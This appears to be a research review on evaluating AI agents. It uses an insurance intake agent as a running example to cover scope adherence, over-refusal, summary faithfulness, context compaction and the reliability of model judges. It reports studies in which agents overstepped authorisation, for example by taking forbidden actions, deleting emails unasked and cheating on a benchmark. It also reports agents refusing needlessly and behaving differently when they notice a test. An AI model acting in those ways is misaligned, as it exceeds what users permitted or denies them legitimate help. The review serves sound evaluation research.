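The judge added 331 violations to the 227 that the script had verified, although a human audit suggests that some of the 331 were false alarms. In 46 of the 331, the agent had obtained the secret but not handed it in, sometimes because it recognised that it had gone out of scope and looked for a permitted solution. Searching the transcripts for the secret would have found only these 46. In the other 285, the agent had tried something forbidden without obtaining the secret. To catch those with code, a developer would have to list every forbidden address, identity and operation in advance.

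Task completion in the unrestricted runs helps to interpret the adherence results. Trinity-large-thinking had the best adherence, with no violation found in 86.7% of its restricted runs, but it completed only 12.2% of tasks even without restrictions, so it may have stayed in scope partly because it couldn't get far enough to leave it. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 81.1% of tasks without restrictions and adhered in 70.0% of restricted runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 71.1% and adhered in 34.4%. The two Claude models show that a more capable agent doesn't necessarily leave its scope more often.

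The design can't measure over-refusal. An agent that did nothing would get a perfect adherence score, and so would one that refused even to try to open the ticket the client had asked for.

### Actions: when a permitted route exists

Most real tasks can be finished without breaking a rule. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 286 such tasks, built from 44 documented cases. In its opening example, a user asks for suggestions about which emails to archive or delete, and the agent archives and deletes some itself. Each task separately lists the results that count as completion and the actions that are unauthorised, so a run can be both complete and out of scope.

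Four current models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, overstepped their scope in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6%, depending on the model, its reasoning setting and the software that ran it. Among completed runs it was 19.1%, so completing the task was no evidence that an agent had stayed within scope. The judge looked only for the listed actions and may have missed others. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. Consultation may have prevented some violations, but the study didn't assign agents to consult the user, so the difference could have other causes.

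Asking too often is a fault, as is acting when the agent should hold back. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) reports how often ten models made each error in short scenarios about files, calendars, purchases and similar matters. Three computer-science students judged whether an agent should act or hold back. GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 55% of the cases where most of the students said it should hold back, and held back in 19% of those where most said it should act. For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the rates were 20% and 29%. Which model is better depends on whether a wrong action does more harm than a needless question.

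The students were often lenient about scope. In twelve scenarios the user hadn't asked for the proposed action, for example when a request to review a calendar led to an edit. In eight of these, most of the students would still have let the agent go ahead. Every model became much more reluctant in these twelve scenarios, so some of the behaviour scored as over-refusal may reflect a stricter view of permission than the students held.

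Pochampally also found that models asked permission less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask in 47.5% of its judgments but asked in only 4.2% of the tasks it carried out. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. Even so, the insurer should test its agent by putting it in the conversation and seeing what it says, rather than by asking it whether "you should be covered" is an acceptable reply.

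### What carries over to ordinary dialogue

The two-part grading in *ScopeBench* carries over quite well. Suppose the intake agent can open a file containing an internal payment estimate of $6,415, which it must not disclose. If "6,415" appears in a message to a customer who hasn't supplied the number, code can prove a violation. A judge would read the other transcripts for remarks such as "around six thousand" or "you should be covered".

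The violation rates from the security tasks don't apply to the intake agent. Those tasks offered no permitted way to reach the goal, so they show how agents behave under maximal pressure. Caldwell and colleagues say that readers should treat the rates as an upper bound for tasks that can be completed by permitted means. The intake agent could always acceptably reply that the adjuster decides, and it could still finish its job by registering the claim.

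Agents may also recognise that they are being tested. The security tasks resemble a well-known type of hacking contest, and an agent that noticed this might behave more cautiously than usual or treat the boundary as part of a game. Nobody knows which effect is larger. A suspiciously convenient payment estimate could also reveal the test, so the insurer would do better to hide it among ordinary file entries.

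The pressure in a dialogue test should also be realistic. In 87 matched pairs of tasks, Zhang and colleagues found more overstepping under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than under planted malicious instructions (17.6%). A test that used only manipulative customers might miss overstepping under ordinary pressure, such as when a worried customer says, "I can't afford a new floor."

There is some evidence that agents are less likely to stay within scope on communication tasks than on other work. *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu et al., 2026) gave agents 110 office requests with boundaries that the user didn't mention. In one, the agent had to book a meeting about an employee's poor performance without revealing the reason on a shared calendar. GPT-6 Astra avoided violations in all five attempts on 72.7% of tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 on 37.3%, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 23.6% and DeepSeek V4 Pro on 9.1%. Where the request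 didn't conflict with a boundary, GPT-6 Astra avoided violations in all five attempts on 96% of file tasks but only 66% of communication tasks, and the other three models also did worse on communication tasks.

These rates are lower than they would be for typical office work, because the researchers selected tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol usually failed. An agent that stopped to ask the user also counted as safe, so the scores don't measure needless caution. Agents that broke a boundary written down in the workspace had usually found the restriction first, so giving an agent access to the rule may not be enough to keep it within scope.

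### Settling a borderline reply

Two reasonable graders could disagree about "A burst pipe is a common claim, and you should be covered." One might read it as a prediction that the insurer will pay, and the other as hedged reassurance. The instruction not to give "any view on coverage" doesn't fully settle this, because it doesn't define "view".

A more detailed scope rule can. *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) breaks an organisation's policies into clauses that state when a rule applies and what it does, for example whether it permits something, prohibits it or sends the user elsewhere. Each test question then comes with a list of what the reply should include and avoid. For the intake agent, the rule could be:

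> When a customer asks about payment, the agent must not state or suggest how likely payment is. It must say that an adjuster decides, and it may say when.

| Reply to "Will the insurance pay for this?" | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "You should be covered." | Overstepping, because it suggests that payment is likely |
| "A burst pipe is a common claim." | Overstepping, because as an answer to this question it suggests the same |
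| "An adjuster decides, and will contact you within two working days." | Within scope |
| "I can't discuss your claim." | Over-refusal, because the agent may say who decides and when |

The second verdict is the most debatable, so the insurer should include that reply in the rule as an example. An insurer that lets its agent explain what the policy covers would need a different rule. Such a rule makes the verdict depend on the insurer's decision rather than on which grader reads the transcript.

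The agent needs to receive the same rule that the graders use. In *ScopeBench*, the graders' version is more detailed than the agent's but links every prohibition to a clause the agent has seen. Without that link, the score would partly measure how well the agent guesses. Clear rules seem to help. When Pochampally gave three models an explicit written policy, they averaged 97–100% accuracy across cases where they should act and cases where they should ask. Formal language seems to matter less. Across the eight models in *ScopeBench*, a casual message and a formal brief produced almost identical violation rates, although individual models varied.

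To test the rule, the insurer can pair each forbidden request with a legitimate one that looks similar, such as "Will the insurance pay?" and "When will I hear whether the insurance will pay?" An agent that reacts only to the word "pay" will treat both alike. Pochampally showed the value of such pairs with a crude keyword rule written with knowledge of the scenarios. It agreed with the students more often than eight of the ten models did, but its decision changed in only 9 of 48 pairs that differed in one relevant feature.

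## How can the faithfulness of an agent's summary be measured?

The adjuster usually reads the intake agent's summary instead of the conversation, so errors in the summary are easy to miss. They can be additions, distortions or omissions. "A plumber confirmed the burst" would be an addition, because nobody mentioned a plumber. "The leak began in June" is a distortion of something the customer did say. Leaving out "last weekend" is an omission.

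To find additions and distortions, a grader takes each statement in the summary and looks for support in the transcript. To find omissions, the grader starts from the transcript and looks for its content in the summary. An evaluator needs both checks, because a summary that contained only the policy number would pass the first, and a full copy of the transcript with one invented sentence would pass the second.

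### Checking each claim

The grader starts by splitting the summary into single claims. *Don't Scroll Back* (2026), a paper on running summaries of dialogue, gives a model instructions for this. The model separates claims joined by words such as "and" or "because", keeps details such as times, negations and conditions, and makes each claim understandable on its own. It is not allowed to use the dialogue while splitting, presumably so that it doesn't correct the summary's mistakes.

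The grader then looks for evidence for each claim in the transcript. The intake agent's summary contains seven claims.

| Claim in the summary | Evidence in the transcript | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| The policy number is HM-20418 | Customer, turn 2 | Yes |
| The water damaged the kitchen floor | Customer, turns 1 and 3 | Yes |
| The water damaged two cupboards | Customer, turn 3 | Yes |
| The cause was a burst pipe | Customer, turn 1 | Yes, as the customer's account |
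| The leak began in June | A neighbour's opinion, which the customer passed on in turn 3 | No |
| The customer shut off the water on Sunday | Customer, turn 3 | Yes |
| The customer has photographs | Customer, turn 4 | Yes |

The supported share is 6/7, or 86%. The verdict on the burst pipe is debatable, because the customer said a pipe had burst but nobody has confirmed it. The claim is supported if adjusters read the "Cause" field as the customer's account, but if they read it as a finding, the claim is unsupported and the share falls to 71%.

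Even 86% is too high a score for a summary that could cause the insurer to deny a valid claim. Under a strict rule, a summary passes only if every claim in it is supported, so the intake summary would fail. Researchers often assume that people apply this rule when they label a whole summary as faithful or unfaithful. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested the assumption on four existing collections of labelled summaries. They had five models judge every sentence separately, then compared the human labels with both the average of those verdicts and the strict rule. The average matched the human labels better for all five models in two collections, and for three of the five in the other two. They also checked 78 sentences that all five models had flagged in summaries people had called faithful, and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. People asked for one overall verdict might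 therefore pass the intake summary, so an evaluator should collect human labels claim by claim.

Splitting a summary into claims that are too small can also cause errors. Suppose a better summary said, "The customer's neighbour thinks the leak began in June." A grader who split this into "The customer has a neighbour" and "The leak began in June" would create an unsupported claim that the summary never made. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) notes that very small claims lose the context needed to check them, and concludes that neither extreme of claim size works best.

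Some errors appear only when claims are read together. "Cause: burst pipe" and "The leak began in June" suggest that a pipe burst in June, which neither the customer nor the neighbour said. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) includes a checklist for conversation summaries with an item for such misleading combinations. But adding checks can make acceptable summaries fail. After a model freely revised its own checklist once, the share of acceptable summaries that passed fell from 78.4% to 54.9%.

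### Checking for omissions

For the reverse check, the evaluator lists the facts the summary should contain, and the grader looks for each one. Coverage is the share of these facts that the summary conveys correctly. An adjuster might require the following seven facts from the intake conversation.

| Required fact | In the summary? |
|---|---|
| The policy number | Yes |
| What the water damaged | Yes |
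| The customer says the pipe burst last weekend | No, the date is missing |
| A neighbour thinks the leak began in June | No, the summary states it as a fact |
| The customer shut off the water on Sunday | Yes |
| The customer has photographs | Yes |
| The agent told the customer "you should be covered" | No |

Coverage is 4/7, or 57%. The June error lowers both scores, since the summary makes a false claim and fails to convey the true one. The agent's remark about insurance coverage is on the list because the customer now expects to be paid, and the adjuster needs to know that before calling.

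The list matters because models are bad at noticing omissions without one. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, paired correct notes, of the kind an AI tool might write after a medical consultation, with copies that each contained one error. They then measured how often a model judge, given the transcript, scored the flawed copy lower, where 0.5 is chance. Eight judge designs scored 0.79–0.94 when the error was an addition or alteration but only 0.50–0.63 when it was an omission. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) also found model judges close to chance at telling complete clinical answers from incomplete ones. Omissions are harder to detect because they leave no text for the judge to compare with the transcript.

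Fox and colleagues, who work at a company that sells evaluation tools, got better results by having a model list the facts in the transcript first and then check each against the note. This caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the correct ones. A single prompt that told the model to follow the same procedure caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both methods missed most omissions, and they did badly when the missing fact was also mentioned elsewhere in the note. An adjuster's own list of facts should make the job easier, because the model would no longer have to work out which facts matter.

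Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, detect omissions by changing the source instead. They replace one fact in a meeting transcript and calculate how much less probable a language model then finds the same summary:

Δ = ℓ(*S* | *X*) − ℓ(*S* | *X*′).

Here *S* is the summary, *X* is the original transcript, *X*′ is the altered one, and ℓ is the average log-probability of the summary's tokens (words or pieces of words). A summary that contains the fact should become less probable under *X*′, giving a large Δ, while one that omits it should hardly change. Given one summary with a fact and one without, the method ranked them correctly about 76–83% of the time, compared with 64% for the best method that used only the text. But after the researchers adjusted for harmless rewording, its accuracy fell to 59–62%, so much of the signal came from wording. It also doesn't measure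 whether the summary reports the fact correctly. Changing "June" to "March" in the intake transcript would make the bad summary less probable, and the method would wrongly count the neighbour's opinion as covered.

### "She said" and "it is so"

Claim checking developed largely on news articles and other documents, whose author usually vouches for the whole text. A conversation has several speakers, who may be mistaken, disagree or change their minds. If the customer had said "two cupboards" and later "sorry, three", a grader who stopped at the first mention would wrongly mark "two cupboards" as supported. The order of events can matter too. The customer agreed to send the report after hearing "you should be covered", and might have added more detail without that reassurance. Some messages make sense only alongside earlier ones. "Yes, I took some" is evidence of photographs only because the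 agent had just asked about them.

The hardest distinction is between what somebody said and what is true. *One note in three* (2026) examined 565 notes from three commercial tools that write up medical consultations. According to Fox and colleagues, two of the tools recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. They had rewritten what the patient said as the doctor's observations.

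A summary can also attribute a claim to the right speaker but change how sure they were. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models reword single sentences from research and radiology reports. Depending on the model, 30–49% of the rewritten sentences expressed a different degree of certainty, and most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to raise it as to lower it. These rates are rough, because human annotators agreed poorly on such shifts. The intake summary fits this tendency, since it left out "my neighbour thinks".

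*DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) sorts the errors in dialogue summaries into ten types. Five concern turns and speakers, and the other five concern what somebody said within a turn. Each speaker's message counts as a separate turn. The examples below show how each error might look in a summary of the intake conversation.

| Level | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Turns and speakers | Wrong turn sequence | "After asking about payment, the customer described the damage." |
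| | Missed turn | No mention of the agent's reply about coverage |
| | Speaker misattribution | "The customer said the loss should be covered." |
| | Speaker identity bias | "She shut off the water", though nobody stated the customer's gender |
| | Viewpoint distortion | "The leak began in June." |
| Within a turn | Wrong linking | "The neighbour shut off the water on Sunday." |
| | Changed meaning | "The neighbour is certain the leak began in June." |
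| | Extrinsic conversation | "The customer said a plumber had come." |
| | Extrinsic context | "The pipe had probably corroded." |
| | Missed conversation | No mention of "last weekend" |

Ramnath and colleagues class the two "missed" errors as incompleteness and treat viewpoint distortion as a separate category, because its importance depends on the stakes. They class the rest as hallucinations. Read literally, their definition of viewpoint distortion would also cover "The customer shut off the water on Sunday", since the agent knows this only from the customer. Attributing every line would make the summary tedious, so an insurer could reasonably require attribution only for statements that are in dispute or could decide the claim.

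Annotators applied the ten types to summaries of 192 conversations between people and an AI assistant. They found at least one hallucination error in 70.3% of the summaries, a missed turn in 29.7%, and a speaker's claim stated as fact in 20.8%. Llama 3.3 70B, an old model, wrote the summaries, so current models may well do better. The annotators were also strict, and the errors were usually small, with most types affecting an average of one sentence in the summaries where they occurred. Viewpoint distortion tended to come near the start of a summary, often because the user had opened by explaining why they needed help and the model repeated the explanation as fact.

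Model judges detected these errors only moderately well. The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty summaries a judge flags and the share of faultless ones it passes, so guessing scores 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best of the four judges at deciding whether a summary contained any hallucination, scoring 68% when its prompt described the error types and 65% with a basic definition. Results varied widely by error type. GPT-5 scored 83% on missed turns and 78% on viewpoint distortion, while Claude scored 60% and 57%. On changed meaning, both were close to guessing, at 55% and 52%, though Ramnath and colleagues suspect that the judges tolerated more rewording than the annotators did. Both judges are more than a year old, but an insurer should still test its own judge on lines like the one about June, because a judge with a good overall score could still be weak there.

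### Testing a summary by its consequences

An evaluator can also give someone the summary without the transcript and check whether they act correctly. An adjuster who read only the summary might reject the claim as a slow leak, whereas one who read the intake transcript would probably phone the customer to ask who had seen the pipe. The test needs a baseline, because two adjusters who read the same transcript may also decide differently.

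Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, using the quarterly reports and earnings calls of large American companies. A model read either the full text or a summary about 4–5% as long, and decided whether the outlook was good, neutral or bad. Its decisions from the summary and the full text differed for 31.5% of the reports and 24.9% of the calls. When it read the full text twice, its decisions differed for 7.0% of the reports and 5.7% of the calls.

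Many of the decisions seem to have changed because the summaries left out qualifications. Caveats, comparisons and similar context made up 25% of the facts in the quarterly reports but only 9% of those in the summaries. Restoring the missing context reversed 37% of the changed decisions, while adding the same number of other facts reversed only 16–19%. Telling the summarising model to keep such qualifications lowered the rate of changed decisions on the reports from 31.5% to 21.2%. These summaries were far more compressed than a claim report needs to be, so the rates for claim reports are likely to differ. But a claim report can also mislead by dropping a phrase such as "my neighbour thinks", even if each line is accurate.

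The consequence test is good at showing which errors matter to a particular reader, but it can't replace claim checking. A summary can be unfaithful even when the reader's decision doesn't change. For example, if the insurer sends an inspector to every water claim, the adjuster will do the same thing whatever the summary says about June. A changed decision also doesn't prove that the original decision was right.

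### When an agent relies on its own summary

A model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a long conversation approaches that limit, the software around the agent often replaces the earlier part with a summary, which is called compaction. A five-turn interview is too short to need this, but a conversation about a claim that lasts several weeks might. If the summary omits an instruction, the agent continues without it.

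Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to". After about 100,000 tokens, the software condensed, or compacted, the conversation, and a scripted user told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletions. The agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards. When the user repeated the instruction after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13.

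Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the instruction. Of the 75 sessions where it was lost, only 28 ended in deletions, so a test of the agent's actions alone would have missed the loss in the other 47.

Wang and colleagues then inserted 15 different instructions into long conversations, coding sessions and research tasks. For each instruction, a judge checked whether the summary had kept it, and a multiple-choice question tested whether a model would follow it. On average, the summaries kept 17% of the instructions. In coding sessions that already contained such instructions, no summarising method kept more than 28.6%. Summaries of shorter histories kept far more, about 90% at 10,000 tokens in one setting. The most effective remedy used a small model to copy the user's standing instructions into a separate list, which the software then attached to every summary. The list kept more than 90%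 of the instructions, and compliance rose from about 54%, close to guessing on a two-option question, to 93–96%.

Common benchmarks can hide these losses. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, varied how often the software condensed an agent's history during long programming and research tasks. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed. But in one benchmark, where agents rebuild an existing program, the summaries omitted some of the task's three rules, which forbade copying the original, using the internet, and deriving the new program from the old one. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, although the summarising prompt had asked for constraints. The average number of missing rules per summary ranged from 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

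The scores stayed level because the goal was fixed and the agent's work was saved in files it could read again, whereas the rules existed only in the conversation. Salle and colleagues found a similar pattern in 44 real coding sessions, which contained 269 user constraints. The summaries lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Overall, they kept 81% of the constraints, far more than in the study by Wang and colleagues. Different models and shorter or more coherent histories could explain the gap, but nobody has tested the two sets of conversations under the same conditions. These results also don't show that lost rules made agents cheat, since the cheating in the programming benchmark began before the first summary.

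Summarising would probably not remove the intake agent's ban on discussing coverage, because software usually keeps the operator's standing instructions outside the summary. It would be more likely to drop a customer's request, such as "please don't call me at work".

Summaries can also contain unsupported additions. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) checked 26,881 summary entries against the results of the agent's tool calls and the previous summary. They found no source for 17.9% of all entries and 67.7% of the open to-do items. These figures are upper limits, partly because a restatement of the user's original task didn't count as having a source. But the additions did affect behaviour. In 29 of 35 failed runs, the action that caused the failure carried out a summary entry, and only 4 of those 29 entries had support. In one case, a user wanted to send a friend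 the film titles the friend had requested. The summary changed this to an instruction to send "the comma-separated movie list", and the agent sent every title it had. Deleting unsupported entries before the agent read the summary made the agent more reliable over repeated runs.

Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* that final success is a poor measure of such summaries, because an error may never become relevant, the agent may recover from it, or the task may fail for unrelated reasons. They instead restore the agent to the moment before compaction and let it continue twice, once with the recent history in full and once with the summary, and count how many more actions are blocked or repeated with the summary. Across 590 such moments, the summary led to 0.108 more blocked actions at the first step, or about one extra for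 every nine continuations. An insurer could similarly have an agent continue a claim from the transcript and from the summary, then compare the next questions it asks.

### Deciding what the summary must contain

Summaries should not be required to keep every detail, because they would then be as long as the transcript. Ramnath and colleagues found that 73.4% of the summaries they studied failed this requirement, which they call unrealistic. Fox and colleagues tried a method that checked about 62 facts per consultation and flagged a note if any was missing. The method flagged 98.7% of the correct notes.

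Which facts are important depends on the reader. The adjuster needs both accounts of when the leak began, while a flooring contractor doesn't need them but does need the size of the damaged area. *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025) applies this to meeting summaries by rating each extracted fact for relevance and using questions to tailor the summary to a reader. However, a reader who prefers short messages may need just as many facts. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tests a precaution against leaving out facts such a reader needs. A model lists one to three must-know points before it sees the user's profile, and then has to include them in the simplified answer.

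The evaluator should list the required facts before anyone sees the summary, because when a summary is fluent, readers can easily accept its choice of facts as natural. An adjuster could read only the transcript and write down each fact that might change what they do next, who said it and how certain they were. A second adjuster could do the same, and the two could settle their differences before grading begins. An existing human summary is not a safe substitute for this list, since Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinicians' notes with the consultation transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note.

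The adjusters also need a written standard for importance. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of facts without one, the models' agreement was barely above chance (kappa 0.18). Kappa was 0.66 with a written rubric, although the graders and some of the facts had also changed. Under the insurer's rubric, a fact might be critical if it could change whether the policy covers the loss, and useful if leaving it out would only mean that the adjuster had to make a phone call.

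A summary should then have to report every critical fact correctly to pass. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) recommends the same approach for medicine, where an omission that endangers the patient should cap the whole score. If the customer's date and the neighbour's opinion are marked as critical, the intake summary fails, however many other facts it covers.

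## How well do model judges find faults in a conversation?

Many of the measurements above rely on a model judge, so their accuracy is limited by how well the judge notices faults. Evaluators can test this by planting a fault in a conversation. They then know what the fault is and where it is, so nobody has to label the conversation afterwards.

### One fault in a pair of conversations

In RankJudge (Tang et al., May 2026), the judge reads two conversations between a user and an assistant, both based on the same source, such as a machine-learning paper or a company's annual report. One conversation contains a single fault in one turn. The judge has to name the worse conversation, the turn with the fault and the type of fault, and gets credit only if all three are right. A judge that guessed would pick the worse conversation half the time, so the other two answers help to separate judges that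 found the fault from judges that were lucky.

There are seven types of fault. The examples show how each might look in the intake agent.

| Fault | What the assistant does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contradiction | Quietly changes an earlier claim | Says that an adjuster decides every claim, and later that an adjuster reviews most claims |
| Evasion | Sounds thorough but avoids the question | Describes the claims process at length when asked who decides about payment |
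| Disorganised reply | Buries the answer among details | Gives the date of the adjuster's call in the middle of advice about photographs |
| Fabricated answer | Invents an answer that the source doesn't contain | Makes up a figure for the deductible |
| Forgotten instruction | Breaks a directive from an earlier turn | Explains the photograph rules again after the customer asked it not to |
| No clarification | Picks one reading of an ambiguous question | Assumes that "When will it be sorted?" refers to the payment |
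| Unnecessary refusal | Declines a question it could answer | Says it can't tell when an adjuster will call, although its instructions say |

Tang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write the good and the faulty conversation separately. If they had copied a good conversation and damaged one reply, a judge could have found the fault by looking for the only difference. Both conversations set up the same difficulty. For the intake agent, both customers would ask whether the insurance will pay. One agent would reply "you should be covered", and the other would explain that an adjuster decides.

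GPT-5.5 also checked each pair in three stages. It first checked that the plan for the two conversations made sense, then that the finished conversations followed it, with the fault in the right turn and no other faults. Finally, it checked that the source supported every factual claim outside the faulty turn. Of 1,200 pairs, 821 passed. Disorganised replies were the hardest fault to plant. GPT-5.5 found no fault when the disorder was mild, and when it was severe, the reply tended to omit or distort a fact as well. Of 174 such pairs, 30 reached the final set, compared with 140 of 171 for unnecessary refusals.

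The researchers then dropped 118 pairs that all the judges had got right or all had got wrong, because these can't show which judge is better. They read 120 of the remaining 703 pairs themselves and removed 17 as ambiguous or mislabelled. They also removed the 34 hardest pairs, because labelling errors were concentrated among the hard ones, which left 652. At the rate they found, the pairs they didn't read would contain about 80 doubtful labels, so at least 7% of the final set is probably still doubtful. This seems to matter little for the ranking of the judges, which barely changed when the researchers put the hardest pairs back.

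### Ratings for 21 judges

The rating method treats each attempt as a match between a judge and a pair of conversations. The judge wins if all three of its answers are right, and otherwise the pair wins. A Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rate players from the results of their matches, then finds the ratings that best fit all the results. On the Elo scale, which is familiar from chess, the estimated probability that a judge gets a pair right is

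*P* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>pair</sub> − *R*<sub>judge</sub>)/400</sup>),

where *R* stands for a rating. A judge has an even chance against a pair with the same rating, and about a 91% chance against a pair rated 400 points lower. One advantage of the method is that a judge doesn't have to attempt every pair. Random samples of a tenth of the results gave nearly the same ranking.

Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 1959 points, followed by GPT-5.5 with 1867. The small open-weight model GPT-OSS 20B came last with 762. The typical pair with a missing clarification was rated about 1525, so the formula gives Gemini 3.1 Pro a 92% chance of judging it correctly and GPT-OSS 20B about 1%. The typical fabricated answer was much easier, with a rating of 849, and GPT-OSS 20B had a 38% chance. The intake agent's failure to follow up the neighbour's remark is closest to a missing clarification, so an insurer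 using a weak judge would probably miss it.

Weaker judges also labelled too many faults as evasion. The lowest-ranked judges overstated evasion's share of the faults by up to 41.6 percentage points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was within 2 points of the true share for every type. Weaker judges may fall back on evasion because almost any poor reply can be described as failing to give the user what they wanted. The ranking hardly changed when Tang and colleagues stopped requiring judges to name the right type, so the weaker judges were also worse at finding the fault. But the label still matters to developers, because an agent that evades questions needs a different fix from one that refuses them.

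Claude Opus 4.7 ranked only eleventh, with 1510 points, below the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6. Tang and colleagues studied its mistakes and wrote four new prompts, which added hints about the fault types, an explicit comparison of the candidate faults, decision rules and step-by-step reasoning. None made it as accurate as its predecessor, Opus 4.6, was with the original prompt. The researchers suggest that Opus 4.7 did too little reasoning. It wrote an average of 549 tokens per pair, compared with 1,723 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They advise developers to change the judge rather than keep adjusting its prompt. This is sensible, but the evidence comes from only one model and four prompts.

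All 21 judges have since had successors, but Tang and colleagues' project page still listed only the original 21 in June 2026, so there are no directly comparable ratings for newer ones. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports results from a related task, in which judges had to find the step where an agent's run went wrong. The four main judges, which included GPT-6 models, all named the same step in only 8 of 70 runs, but in 68 runs at least two of them were within one step of each other. Judges that roughly agree on where a run went wrong can still fail on RankJudge, which requires the exact turn.

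### Do judges favour their own model's work?

GPT-5.5's second place is suspect because the model also wrote the conversations. To test this, Tang and colleagues had Opus 4.7 write a smaller set, which yielded 107 usable pairs. GPT-5.5 fell from rank 2 to rank 7, and Opus 4.7 rose from rank 11 to rank 3. The other 19 judges kept almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.979. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first on both sets.

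The researchers call this self-preference, which usually means that a model favours its own output. But one model wrote both conversations in each pair, so GPT-5.5 couldn't gain anything by favouring its own writing. More likely, a model easily recognises the kind of fault it would write itself. The swap also makes Opus 4.7's poor result harder to interpret, because at least some of its weakness was specific to faults that GPT-5.5 had written.

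Self-preference in the usual sense appears when models grade each other's work. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models* (2026), a project scored about 9 percentage points higher on average when its own writer graded it than when other models did. Claude Opus 5.5 instead scored its own projects 7 points lower than the other graders did, probably because it was one of the harshest graders overall. To separate self-preference from strictness, an evaluator has to compare how strictly a judge grades its own work with how strictly it grades other models' work. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of instruction-following over several turns, GPT-OSS 120B was on average 3.8 points stricter than Claude Opus 4.6, yet it scored its own replies half a point higher than Claude did.

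Not every study finds the effect. After allowing for each judge's leniency and each model's ability, *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), another multi-turn benchmark, found that judges gave models from their own family only 0.4 points extra, which could easily be chance. A model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes research that uses tasks with checkable answers to separate bias from real quality. Nobody can predict how large the effect will be in a new setting, so the safest choice is a judge from a different developer than the agent's. In a test with planted faults, the model that writes the faults should not also be a judge.

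### Order, length and tone

Early model judges often preferred whichever answer came first, and preferred long answers to short ones. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested whether this is still true. They asked judges to choose the better of two answers, changed something that shouldn't matter, and asked again. Judges sometimes give a different verdict when asked an identical question, so the researchers also repeated the original question and subtracted the changes in verdict that this produced.

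The order in which answers appear now hardly affects verdicts. Swapping the answers changed at most 6% of verdicts for five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared with 37% and 21% for two judges from 2024. The effect of length has reversed. All five newer judges switched away from the better answer too often when the researchers padded it, although the prompt told them to ignore length. Emotional tone still affected verdicts about as much as it did in 2024. On questions with definite answers, padding and emotional rewording lowered the five judges' average accuracy from 94–98% to 77–84%.

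Some of this may not be bias. A padded answer is slightly worse for the reader, and the emotional versions may have been less clear, since an old model wrote them and nobody checked their clarity separately. The answers were also single replies, many of them to maths and science questions. Still, the results suggest that a judge might mark the intake agent down for a warm reply that a customer who can't afford a new floor might appreciate. The insurer can test this by having the judge grade a plain and a sympathetic version of the same correct answer.

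### Long transcripts and repeated gradings

Judges can also struggle to find faults when the whole transcript is long. *AgentProcessBench* (2026) measured how well judges find the first error in an agent's run. Their accuracy was 11 to 22 percentage points lower on the longest quarter of the runs. Their accuracy at judging individual steps fell less, by 4 to 13 points. Strong models generally lost less accuracy, and a version of Gemini that reasoned before answering stayed fairly stable. A five-turn interview is far too short for this to matter, but the full record of a disputed claim might be long enough.

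A judge can also give different results when it grades the same transcript twice. The newer judges in the study by Lukassen and colleagues repeated 91–98% of their verdicts on everyday requests, but small inconsistencies add up over many criteria. If a judge repeats each verdict 98% of the time, independently of the others, it would repeat all eight verdicts in the intake rubric only 85% of the time. This matters especially when a pass requires meeting every relevant criterion, as in *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, because one changed verdict can then reverse the result. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, the same grader scored each finished project three times, and the three scores differed by almost 4 percentage points on average and were identical for only 12% of the projects.

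Averaging several gradings reduces this variation but doesn't remove a judge's consistent errors. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, found that each judge scored consistently but erred in its own direction, so repetition only made a biased estimate more precise. The choice of judge can therefore matter more than the number of gradings. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that judges agreed with their own earlier verdicts 86% of the time but with other judges only 76%. In *ComplexIF*, the most lenient judge scored the same replies 7.0 points higher than the strictest, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 differed by only 1.8 points. An insurer that changed its agent and its judge at once couldn't tell which change had moved the score.

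### Comparing two conversations or grading one

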